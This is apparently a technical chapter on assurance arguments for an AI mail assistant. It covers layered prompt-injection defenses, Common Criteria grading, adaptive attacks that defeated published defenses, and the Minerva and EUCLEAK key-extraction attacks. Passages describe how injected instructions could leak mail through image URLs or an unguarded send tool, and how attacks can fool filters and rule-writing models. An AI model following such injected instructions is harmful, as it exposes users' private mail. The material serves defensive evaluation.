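They began with the claim that users of the standard want to make, that a product correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimize risk to assets. They then wrote out the standard's requirements and objectives as an argument for this claim, in a diagram that links each claim to the claims or evidence below it. They kept the standard's wording where possible and did not fill in steps missing from its reasoning. Graydon then examined each part of the diagram for vague terms, hidden assumptions, fallacies and missing evidence, and went back to the standard to check which problems were in the standard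 itself and which came from the diagram.

The review produced 173 issues, 52 of which turned out not to be faults in the standard. Of the remaining 121 issues, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations, and 33 were other problems, mostly vague wording.

A security target must include an explanation of its choice of assurance requirements, but the explanation doesn't have to be convincing. Earlier editions of the methodology accepted any explanation without obvious inconsistencies, and the 2022 edition adds only that it must be coherent. A buyer may therefore believe that an evaluator has judged the amount of testing adequate for the stated threats when nobody has.

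The standard also doesn't require enough evidence that the delivered product came from the source code that evaluators examined. At some levels, the developer must have a system that can build the product automatically, but having one doesn't show that the developer used it for the delivered version. An agent maker can avoid this problem by keeping build records that connect each release to the code in the trace table.

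Graydon and Kelly also found that the standard is meant to produce a clear security problem definition but doesn't require evaluators to judge whether the definition is clear. This criticism applies only partly to actual evaluations, because the 2022 methodology requires evaluators to check that policies and assumptions are clear enough to understand. For threats, however, it requires only that each has a threat agent, an asset and an adverse action.

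They had deliberately left the methodology document out of the review, arguing that a standard should be clear by itself. The study was also limited to the 2009 version of the standard. Graydon did the analysis alone over several weeks, and he had no particular expertise in software security, so he skipped the step of looking for contrary evidence from similar systems. The study included no objective measure of how serious an issue was and no comparison with an ordinary review. The total of 121 is therefore a poor measure of how bad the standard is, but it does show that repeated expert review had left many gaps in the reasoning.

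For the mail assistant, the reviewer should be someone who did not write the justifications. To check the claim that "mail content can leave the assistant by mail, in an invitation, through a shared calendar or in a call to a third-party tool", the reviewer would look in the code for a fifth route. The assistant's own display might be one. If it loads images from web addresses in a summary, an injected instruction could put private text into an image's address, and the attacker's server would receive that text without the assistant sending any mail.

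## Combining layers and components from different makers

The repaired justification for T1 mentions the model's training (M1) and the mail filter (M2) but doesn't depend on either. A maker may want to claim more for them, since an attack has to get past both. Whether that claim is sound depends on how often they miss the same attacks. The assistant also includes a model, a tool server and libraries from other companies. Even if each part works as its maker describes, the product can fail because one part relies on something that no other part provides.

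### The arithmetic of layers

Security advice nearly always favors several layers of defense, but, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains, "nobody says what a layer is worth." The usual calculation multiplies the layers' miss rates. The exact rule for three filters, A, B and C, is:

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A missed) × P(C misses | A and B missed)

The vertical bar means "given that." Multiplying the filters' ordinary miss rates is correct only if their misses are independent, meaning that an attack that got past A is no more likely than any other to get past B.

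Suppose each filter misses 10% of attacks. The table compares the case where misses are independent with one where an attack that has passed one filter has a 60% chance of passing the next.

| | Independent | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| A misses | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B misses what A missed | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C misses what A and B missed | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| All three miss | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| At least one success in 100 independent attempts | 10% | 97% |

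The last row is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, where *p* is the chance that all three filters miss. A maker who tests each filter alone could measure 10% every time in both cases, and so couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, converts a joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would achieve it. For layers with equal miss rates, this number is the logarithm of the joint rate divided by the logarithm of the single-layer rate. In the example, the three overlapping filters each have a miss rate of 0.1 and together have a miss rate of 0.036. They are therefore equivalent to ln 0.036 / ln 0.1, or about 1.4, independent filters.

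Repeated attempts are seldom fully independent either, which helps the defender. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The 97% in the table is therefore probably too pessimistic, but a single-attempt figure is far too optimistic for a mail assistant, because a stranger can send a hundred emails at almost no cost.

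### How much real layers overlap

Yang measured the overlap among checks on agents' actions, using a test set of 1,119 proposed actions, including 560 that the checks should have blocked. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
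| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In one pair of judges, both Anthropic models, the second missed 29 of the 59 actions that the first missed. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. A DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models about as much as the Anthropic models' misses overlapped with each other.

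The rules combined much better with a judge, though Yang doesn't claim their misses are independent. The study found no overlap beyond chance, but there were too few joint misses to rule it out. On another team's collection of risky shell commands, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about halfway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible. Nobody was trying to beat the checks, whereas an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

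A layer can also be independent of the others but weak. The rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked in cases about cloud services and similar areas, which they were not written to cover. Adding a set of cloud rules lowered their overall miss rate by a fifth. But the rules and three judges together stopped no more actions than before, because the judges were already catching the actions that the new rules blocked. Improving one layer may therefore add nothing to the whole defense.

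Prompt-injection detectors show a similar pattern. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found that each detector had some blind spots of its own, but missed attacks were densest in one category, labeled "hidden_tricky."

The most likely reason is that some attacks are hard for anything that judges by reading the text. An injected line that looks like an ordinary business request gives both the filter and the assistant's model little to detect. Yang estimates that this shared difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the method, and can't identify the cause of the rest. Disguise doesn't seem to be the common weakness, since encoded or indirect commands got past two judges at once less often than plain ones did, although these cases were few.

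The design of a test also affects what it can show. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three questions that researchers often confuse:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful result past each safeguard, using a different message for each?
- Does the same message get past both safeguards?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the assembled product?

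The product rule describes how layers handle the same message, but a customer faces attacks on the assembled system. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards separately and found that, for 47% of harmful requests, an attack got past all six. When they attacked the six together, 57% of requests got through. The best safeguard alone let through 65%, so adding the other five lowered the rate by 8 percentage points, rather than the 18 that the separate tests suggested.

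Adding layers can also make a product less useful. With a seventh safeguard added, the assembled product failed to answer 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard would have refused on its own. The experiments used old open models and attacks on chatbots, so the percentages probably don't apply to a current agent. But an assembled product can still behave differently from its parts, so its maker has to test it as a whole.

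A maker has to decide how to count cases that a layer refers to a person. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of the actions if every referral counted as a catch, and 9.8% if none did. Because people often approve harmful actions, the maker of the mail assistant should count as catches only the share of referrals that users reject in tests.

### Arguing for independence or doing without it

The most direct evidence for a joint miss rate is a test of all the layers on the same attacks. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in a thousand gets through, a maker must run about 3,000 test attacks and have none succeed. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a determined attacker will look for the kind that every layer misses.

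The maker should also look for shared causes of failure. Two layers may use the same model, read the same text, run on the same host or depend on the same setting. Some of these are easy to overlook. Progent, for example, is a defense that checks an agent's tool calls against exact rules, but a language model writes those rules and can loosen them after reading a tool's results. An injection that deceives this model could therefore weaken the check. Narisetty and colleagues tried such an attack, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for an ordinary injection, so it didn't help the attacker. However, they tried only one handwritten attack on a small model, and it may have been a poor one.

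In the mail assistant, M1 and M2 both have to recognize hostile text in the same email, so the maker has no reason to expect their misses to be independent. The outbound gate (M3) refuses all unlisted addresses and lets all listed ones through to the confirmation step (M4). Its miss rate for leaks to listed addresses is therefore 100%, and only M4 can stop them. Multiplying the gate's average miss rate by M4's would hide this, so the maker has to separate leaks to listed addresses from leaks to unlisted ones before multiplying miss rates.

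Without evidence that the layers are independent, the maker can still put an upper bound on the combined miss rate. If all the layers receive the same input and any one of them can block an attack, together they miss no more than the best layer alone. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks then support a claim that together they miss at most 10%. The bound can fail if one layer changes another's input, such as by rewriting the email. The maker can avoid this problem by basing the argument on an exact rule, as in the repaired justification for T1.

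### How Common Criteria treats combined products

A certified component doesn't make the product around it secure. Part 5 of Common Criteria warns that using one gives no formal assurance about how the components interact, or about vulnerabilities that result from combining them. The standard calls the part that provides services the base component and the part that uses them the dependent component. For smart cards, SOG-IS's *ETR for composite evaluation* (2024) identifies these as the platform and the application. (SOG-IS is a group of European certification authorities.)

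Composed assurance packages apply to combinations of components that have each been evaluated. The developer of the dependent component must provide "reliance information" describing what that component relies on from the base component. Evaluators test the interfaces it relies on and look for weaknesses in the combination. At the lowest level, the base component's developer doesn't need to take part. Because evaluators get limited design information, these packages only cover attackers up to "Enhanced-Basic," one step above the lowest attack potential, even though each component alone may have much higher assurance.

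Composite evaluation covers the whole product and reuses the results for the base. European certifiers originally created it for smart cards, according to SOG-IS's *Composite product evaluation* (2024). It saves work when a company puts several applications on one certified platform, as ENISA's *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices* explains. Two of its requirements are especially useful for agents. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) describes ADV_COMP as a check that the product fulfills what the base requires of the dependent component, and ALC_COMP as a check that the combined versions are the ones evaluated.

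### Writing down guarantees and needs

An agent maker can use the same idea without an evaluation by listing what each part guarantees and what it needs from the other parts. The maker then claims that each part's guarantees hold if its needs are met. For the parts to work together, every need must match another part's guarantee or a stated assumption.

The maker should also look for components that rely on each other for the same check. Suppose the gate relies on a mail library to reject malformed addresses, but according to the library's guide, callers must check addresses first. Neither component then checks them. The best place to start is with sentences in a component's documentation that contain "must," "only if" or "do not use," because these usually state needs.

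The room-booking tool from the running example runs on a server that belongs to another company. Its part of the mail assistant might look like this:

| Part | Guarantees | Needs | What meets the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room-booking server | Nothing that the argument uses | A date, a time and a number of people | The connector |
| Connector, the framework code that talks to the server | The server receives only those three values, and the model receives only a room number and a yes or no | The tool's process has no other route to the mailbox or the model | The sandbox |
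| Sandbox, a library from another maker | A process inside it can open only listed files and contact only listed addresses | Every tool process starts inside it with the right lists, on a sound host | The framework's startup code and E3 |

The server is untrusted, and the maker can't pin code that runs on someone else's machine. The connector's limits therefore have to hold no matter what the server sends, including a malicious instruction that another customer typed into a room's name.

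The table also shows what the maker has to reconsider when a feature changes. If users want directions to the room, the server must return free text, so the connector can no longer guarantee that the model sees only a room number and a yes-or-no answer. The framework could mark the directions as coming from the server and show them to the user without passing them to the model.

If the maker chooses to label data as trusted or untrusted, unlabeled data must be treated as untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed version of FIDES, a system that tracks such labels, treats unlabeled data as trusted. A single connector that omits labels could then give a stranger's text the same standing as the user's request.

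A rented model also needs an entry, even though the argument treats it as untrusted. Test results for M1 apply only to the model the supplier actually provides. In Yang's study, requests for Claude Opus 5 went to the older Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was the response field that names the model. A maker who cites test results for a particular model should have the framework record that field on every call.

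### Minerva

In March 2019, researchers at Masaryk University found they could extract the private signing key from a certified smart card, the Athena IDProtect. They called the attack Minerva. The card ran on a chip with a cryptographic library, the Atmel Toolbox, which had its own certificate. sec-certs' *Cryptographic Library ATMEL Toolbox 00.03.11.05* gives the library's assurance level as EAL5 with additions.

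The toolbox could make signatures with ECDSA, a common algorithm that needs a new secret random number, the nonce, for every signature. If *x* is the private key, *k* the nonce, *h* a number computed from the message and *n* a public constant, the signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, with

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* *x*) mod *n*

Anyone who has the message and its signature knows *h*, *r* and *s*, and can solve the equation for *x* if they also learn *k*. Partial information about the nonces of many signatures is also enough to recover *x*.

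The Athena card leaked such information through the time it took to sign. It ran a loop once for each bit of the nonce, at about 0.37 milliseconds per bit, so signatures with shorter nonces finished sooner. About half of all random nonces have the full length, a quarter are one bit shorter, an eighth are two bits shorter, and so on. An attacker can therefore time many signatures, take the fastest and assume that their nonces were short. The attacker then computes the key from these clues with a mathematical technique called lattice reduction. The research group CRoCS reports in *Minerva* that the attack needed 2,100 signatures, an ordinary card reader and a laptop, and took about 30 minutes, including collecting the signatures.

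Atmel had warned about this. Its security target for the toolbox listed "secure" and "fast" versions of the signing functions. In a note, Atmel explained that the fast functions had no protection against attacks that measure a chip's power consumption, and "must not be used for secure data." The note was not perfectly clear, because the entries for fast signing refer to it, but its list of affected functions leaves out the signing group and includes only the multiplication that signing depends on. NXP, which had bought Athena in 2015, confirmed to the researchers that the card used the fast version.

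ANSSI (2012), France's cybersecurity agency, had certified the card in May 2012. Sec-certs' *Athena OS755/IDProtect v6 avec application IAS-ECC sur composant AT90SC28872RCU* records that the certificate had the highest grade for vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.5. But according to CRoCS, the card's security requirements explicitly excluded ECDSA, so the grade didn't cover ECDSA signatures. The card also had an American FIPS 140-2 certificate. Its documents included a claim that the card resisted side-channel attacks, which use clues such as timing or power, but the scheme didn't require the laboratory to test that claim. A buyer would have learned from SecureIDNews' *Athena Smartcard platform receives multiple security certifications* (2012) that the card had three certifications and supported digital signatures.

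In terms of guarantees and needs, the toolbox protected a key only if the card's software called the secure functions. The card's software didn't meet that need. Several people could have noticed:

- Athena's developers had the best chance, because they chose which function to call.
- The card's evaluators could have compared the software with the toolbox's guidance, which is the purpose of ADV_COMP. With ECDSA outside the requirements, they probably had no reason to examine the signing call.
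- The FIPS laboratory could have timed some signatures but didn't have to.
- A careful buyer could have found the exclusion in the card's documents and the warning in the toolbox's. The software was secret, so the buyer would still have had to time the card to learn which function it used.

As with Taiwan's identity cards, the documents stated the condition but nothing enforced it. NXP told the researchers that the vulnerability was in Atmel's library, but *Minerva* suggests that the card used the insecure functions by mistake. CRoCS also criticizes Atmel for offering them at all, calling the idea "pointless and dangerous." The card maker broke a condition that Atmel had made easy to break. NXP said it no longer bases new products on the vulnerable code, but cards already in use remain vulnerable because they are almost impossible to update.

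### An unguarded path beside the guarded one

Agent frameworks can repeat Atmel's mistake. Suppose the mail assistant's framework has a `send_mail` function that goes through the outbound gate and a `send_raw` function that skips it so that companies can send newsletters faster. The documentation includes a warning not to use `send_raw` for private mail. Sooner or later, a developer will do so anyway because it is quicker or because the gate rejected a test message.

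The danger is greater in an agent because the model chooses tools while it runs. Athena's developers chose the fast function before they sold the card, and an attacker could not influence that choice. If `send_raw` is among an agent's tools, an attacker can request it through an injected instruction. A general-purpose tool such as a command line creates the same problem if it can reach the mail server.

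The best remedy is to put the gate at the single point where the framework connects to the mail server, so that both functions have to pass through it. If some customers need to send without the check, the maker can supply a function for this in a separate package, with a name such as `send_without_recipient_check`. The framework should never offer that function to the model as a tool, and an automatic check can block a release if the assistant's own code calls it.

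The maker should also disable `send_raw` in the configuration that the coverage argument describes if the argument doesn't cover the function. On the Athena card, ECDSA was left switched on in the product despite being excluded from the argument.

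## Testing whether each mitigation does what the argument says

The repaired justification for T1 relies on an outbound gate that refuses every address not on the user's list. The maker also needs evidence that the gate, and every other mitigation the argument depends on, works as described. How much evidence is enough depends on the attacker, because a gate that withstands a stranger working for ten minutes may fail against a specialist working for two months.

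### How Common Criteria grades an attack

Common Criteria gives evaluators a points table for the effort an attack takes:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 17 for six, 19 for longer |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
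| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if shared under a confidentiality agreement, 7 if limited to certain teams, 11 if known to a few individuals |
| Access to the product | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialized, 7 if custom-made, 9 for several custom-made kinds |

One factor can often replace another, as when better equipment saves time, and evaluators count the cheapest combination. The total for the easiest successful attack limits the AVA_VAN grade (the grade for vulnerability analysis) that a product can hold:

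| Points | Attack potential needed | Highest grade possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Whoever writes a security target uses the same points to decide which grade to claim. They list the attacks that must not succeed, score each one and take the highest score. If that score is Moderate, the product has to resist Moderate attackers, so they must claim AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. A single successful attack worth 21 points disproves a claim of AVA_VAN.5.

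The standard works through an example of a terminal that asks for a code of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 3456. In the worst case the user picks a four-digit code, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possibilities. The terminal locks after six wrong attempts but resets its count after five minutes, so an attacker can try 60 codes an hour without locking it and needs about 42 hours on average. A layman can do this within a week with no special equipment or knowledge, so the attack gets 1 point and the terminal fails every grade.

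### Grading the mail assistant's attackers

The maker can score the attackers in the threat model in the same way. These four are examples:

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who copies a published attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, Basic |
| A fraudster who spends two weeks adapting attacks to this assistant | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5, Basic |
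| A toolmaker's expert with confidential documentation and a month to spend | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13, Enhanced-Basic |
| An expert who spends two months with custom attack software and rented computers | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17, Moderate |

If none of the four attackers may succeed, the maker has to aim for AVA_VAN.4. An office that worries only about the first two could accept AVA_VAN.2. Either way, the tests should involve as much effort as the attackers in the threat model would make. Testing with a public collection of injected emails covers only the first attacker, even if the maker's threat model names the fourth.

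The totals are low because anyone can buy a copy of the assistant to practice on, and anyone can send the user an email. The code example also shows how to treat a filter that sometimes fails. Suppose the filter (M2) misses one injected email in a thousand and attempts are independent. An attacker who sends one a minute gets past it in about 17 hours on average, which adds no points for time. Pausing mail from a suspicious sender helps only until the attacker opens another account.

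The standard warns that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a type of technology, so a maker should publish each factor's score as well as the total.

The grade also affects which sources evaluators are expected to follow. For AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, they need only follow those such as security mailing lists and bulletins, but from AVA_VAN.3 upward, their search should include conference papers and university theses. Researchers publish many of the best attacks on agents in papers, so the lower grades are a poor choice for a product that depends on a filter.

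### Why a fixed benchmark is weak evidence

The attacks in a fixed benchmark were written by people who hadn't yet seen the defense being tested, but an attacker who has seen it can keep changing the attack until it works.

To measure the difference, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their software repeatedly wrote attack texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the scores to write better texts. The team also held an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

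| Approach | Defense | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
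| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knew the design |

Most of these defenses originally had attack success rates close to zero. MetaSecAlign's published rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% in the same setting. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1% of that benchmark's fixed attacks. The low figures were accurate for the attacks in the benchmark but wrong as predictions of what attackers could achieve.

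The success rates don't show which defense is best, because the team tested each one on different tasks. RPO and Circuit Breakers try to stop users from getting harmful content out of a model, which is a different problem from the mail assistant's. The team also used older models, and newer ones resist injection better.

A more important limit for a coverage argument is that the team deliberately didn't measure how much effort the attacks took. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power, and their search attack on the filters could see each filter's confidence score. A 96% success rate therefore shows that a defense can be broken, but it can't determine how many points the attack deserves. The contest suggests that the effort is often modest. Participants got only limited feedback from the systems, yet they produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 123 on the filters in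 their strictest setting. In a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A maker should therefore have both people and software attack the assistant, and tell the people how the defenses work.

Testers also need a reliable way to recognize when an attack has succeeded. The team found that models used as automatic graders can be fooled, and checked every attack by hand. For most of the mail assistant's threats, a tester can avoid this problem by checking what the mail server sent.

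Even a good adaptive test cannot prove that a defense is secure, so the maker should report who tried to break it, for how long and with what information.

### Testing a defense outside the model

Defenses that check an agent's actions with ordinary code, as the outbound gate does, might do better, but there is much less evidence about them. Most of the published figures come from fixed benchmarks, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, although some developers have attacked their own systems.

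The adaptive attack on Progent, which checks tool calls against rules written by a model, belongs to this small group. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the team repeated the experiment three times.

| Application | No defense | Progent, ordinary attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
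| Workspace (including mail and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth. To deceive the model that writes the rules, the adaptive attack presented the malicious action as harmless, which probably also made the agent less likely to carry it out. The Progent paper reports success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for attacks on the same component with a stronger model. These results are consistent with exact checks being harder to get past than filters, but they don't establish it.

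The Workspace row is the most relevant to a mail assistant, but it doesn't show whether Progent works, because the agent ignored the injected instructions even with no defense. This was apparently because most tasks only asked it to read and summarize. Without the "no defense" column, a reader could have taken 0.0% for a perfect result. A maker should always run the same attacks with the mitigation switched off, and choose tasks that require the assistant to send or change something.

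The defense also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Some of the security may have come from the agent doing less.

### What a run of clean trials supports

Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%, because at any higher rate the tester would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. Solving

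(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is very close to 3/*n*. So 300 clean trials support the claim "below 1%", and 30 support only "below 10%".

One success in 300 attacks raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. After fixing the weakness, the maker needs 300 new attacks to establish a new bound, because a clean result on the same 300 shows only that the fix works on attacks the maker has already seen. The standard similarly warns evaluators who find errors in a sample of evidence that correcting those errors may not restore confidence in the rest. The evaluators may have to enlarge the sample or stop sampling altogether.

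Repeated runs can also mislead. In the test by Trajectory Labs that Anthropic published, every model faced each of 72 scenarios ten times. If a model had resisted all 720 attempts, the bound for those 72 scenarios would be about 0.4%. But the bound for other scenarios of the same kind would be about 4%, because repeating a scenario adds no variety and the sample is still only 72.

A laboratory's figure must also be for the right number of attempts, as shown by the Claude Opus 4.5 results that Narisetty and colleagues cite. That test and the one by Trajectory Labs both involved coding agents, so neither gives a rate for a mail assistant.

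The bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Common Criteria considers sampling reliable when the evidence is fairly uniform, for example because it all comes from one well-defined process. Attacks on an agent are not uniform in this way, because the attacker can choose a kind that nobody sampled. MetaSecAlign's 2% attack success rate would have had a low upper bound, but that bound would not have applied to the attacks that succeeded 96% of the time.

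### Evidence for each kind of mitigation

Different mitigations therefore need different evidence:

| Mitigation | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| M1: the model's training | Adaptive attacks by people and software |
| M2: mail filter | Adaptive attacks by testers who know the filter, and its false alarms on ordinary mail |
| M3: outbound gate | Code review or proof, plus tests of unusual addresses and every outgoing route |
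| M4: confirmation | Tests that the framework sends exactly what it shows, plus a user study |
| M5: credential isolation | Code review, plus attacks from inside the sandbox |
| M6: pinned tool descriptions | Code review, plus attempts to substitute a changed description |
| M7: log and alerts | Planted incidents, with the time until the user acts |
| M8: no writing to memory after reading outside text | Code review, plus an attempt to write after each kind of reading |

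Random trials are a poor substitute for reading the code when a mitigation is an exact rule. A tester could send mail to 300 random unlisted addresses, see the gate refuse them all, and miss that its code compares display names instead of addresses. A reviewer who reads the comparison would spot the bug at once.

A proof covers every case, but only for the thing it describes. If the maker proves that a design is secure, someone still has to check that the code follows the design. The highest levels of Common Criteria leave the same gap, because they require formal verification of the specification but not of the implementation, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023).

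The standard's methodology also lists conditions under which enforcement code tends to fail. Evaluators should try malformed input, interrupt a command halfway, fill the log and flood the alert queue. The mail assistant's maker could restart the framework after the user approves a message but before it is sent, and check that the assistant doesn't send something else. The maker could also fill the disk that holds the log to see whether the assistant stops or continues without logging its actions.

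Confirmations need two kinds of evidence because M4 depends on both code and people. Reviewers can check that the screen shows the real recipient and text, but only a study can show whether users notice a harmful request. Under the methodology, evaluators must assume the worst case when a mechanism depends on a human choice, such as a password. For M4, this means using the results for tired users, such as the 5% rejection rate late in the sessions of Anthropic's experiment. The study should also hide a few harmful requests among many harmless ones, as an attacker would. It needs many participants, since a hundred decisions by one person mostly show how careful that person is.

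### EUCLEAK

A flaw can remain even when all this evidence looks excellent. EUCLEAK is a weakness in security chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers of them. These chips protect products such as passports, computers and the hardware keys people use to log in to websites. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. In that time, the chips and the flawed part of their software library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

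Like Minerva, the flaw exposed the nonce in ECDSA signatures. To sign, a chip has to find the inverse of the nonce *k*. Infineon's code did this with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions with remainder, and the time each step took depended on the numbers involved. To protect *k*, the code first multiplied it by a random number *m*, so that the timing revealed only the product. But *m* had just 32 bits. An attacker who knows the product can use a computer to search the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of *m*, find *k* and then calculate the private key *x*.

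Roche, a researcher at the French security company NinjaLab, had no access to the source code and started from public documents. The target was the YubiKey 5, a popular login key whose private keys can't be read or chosen, so Roche practiced on a cheap programmable smart card with a similar Infineon chip. This card accepted private keys that Roche chose and could verify signatures, which involves the same inversion on public numbers. Roche found no weakness in the main part of the calculation, but then noticed that the inversion took a different amount of time on each run. The first attack, in 2023, failed, and Roche gave up the project that summer. Roche resumed it in early 2024, and by April the attack worked on a YubiKey.

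An attacker needs the victim's key for a few minutes, and has to open its case, record the chip's electromagnetic signals, and close the case again so the owner doesn't notice. The equipment costs about €10,000. Roche used an oscilloscope that added another €30,000, but thought a cheaper one would have been enough. The calculation afterwards took about 24 hours. If an account also requires a password, the attacker has to steal that first. Roche advised people to keep using the keys, because they still protect against phishing, which is far more common.

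Roche's project lasted more than two years with long pauses. If the actual work took three months, the general points table gives the attack 10 points for time, 6 for expertise, 1 for access and 4 for equipment. The total of 21 is High, which contradicts the AVA_VAN.5 grade. If the work took six months, the total is 28 and the grade stands. Someone who already has working attack software needs less than a week, which lowers the total to 12. These figures are rough because certifiers may use other values for smart cards, but they show that a grade can fall sharply when somebody publishes an attack, even though the product hasn't changed.

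Although the laboratories could read the source code, their 80 evaluations of related chips and library versions probably provided far less assurance than 80 independent examinations would have, because laboratories reuse earlier results and tend to look for the same things. Roche's advantage seems to have been persistence and a practice device that showed what was happening inside. An agent maker can similarly give testers a copy of the assistant that displays the filter's scores and the framework's decisions.

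Roche told Infineon, the affected manufacturers and the French and German certifiers about the attack in April 2024. In late July, Infineon reported a working patch that used a mask as long as the numbers it protects. It offered Roche a patched chip to examine. Roche declined because the fix would have been hard to check without the source code, and left the job to the evaluation laboratory. When the attack became public in September, the patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation as far as NinjaLab knew. By March 2025 Infineon had made no public statement, according to a talk by Roche (2025), also titled *EUCLEAK*. Roche listed new library versions for the more recent chips but none for the oldest family, which includes the YubiKey's chip.

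BSI, the German certifier, announced within weeks that the national identity card was safe, because German official documents don't use the affected combination of chip and library. It later issued three new certificates for Infineon trusted platform modules with updated software, as heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports. These chips protect a computer's startup. BSI was still analyzing other products and expected manufacturers to inform their own customers.

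Yubico had already been replacing Infineon's library with its own and shipped the change in May 2024, but a YubiKey can't take new firmware, so many owners had no fix available. The company considered the risk low and said it would decide on replacements case by case, while early customer reports suggested that it was turning individuals down, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. The flaw was also avoidable. Infineon's competitor STMicroelectronics said its certified chips compute the inverse with a different algorithm that always takes the same time.

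### Known vulnerabilities in certified products

EUCLEAK could be an exception. Janovsky and colleagues looked at certified products in general, comparing their names and versions with the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates (5%) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (7%).

Most of the vulnerabilities (59%) became public after the product was certified. The other 41% were already public by then, but the certified version may have included patches for some of them, which the documents often don't mention. The most common weaknesses, such as buffer overflows and poor input checking, were similar to those in open-source software.

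The team also tested whether products evaluated at stricter levels tend to have fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value indicates this pattern.

| Requirement | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |

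A higher EAL made practically no difference to the number of known vulnerabilities, but vulnerabilities in products with higher levels were less severe on average. The team calls the relationship between EAL and severity strong, but a correlation of −0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the ranking.

The data have serious gaps. The method found a matching product record for only 684 certificates, or 13%, and counted the others as having no known vulnerability, so the shares of 5% and 7% are minimums. When the team checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand, 89% of the matches were right. The method also counts flaws in parts of a product that the evaluation excluded. The correlations leave out smart cards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the database, and so don't cover products like those affected by EUCLEAK.

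A correlation can't show that the evaluations caused the lower severity, either. Products with high levels may be simpler, or fewer researchers may study them.

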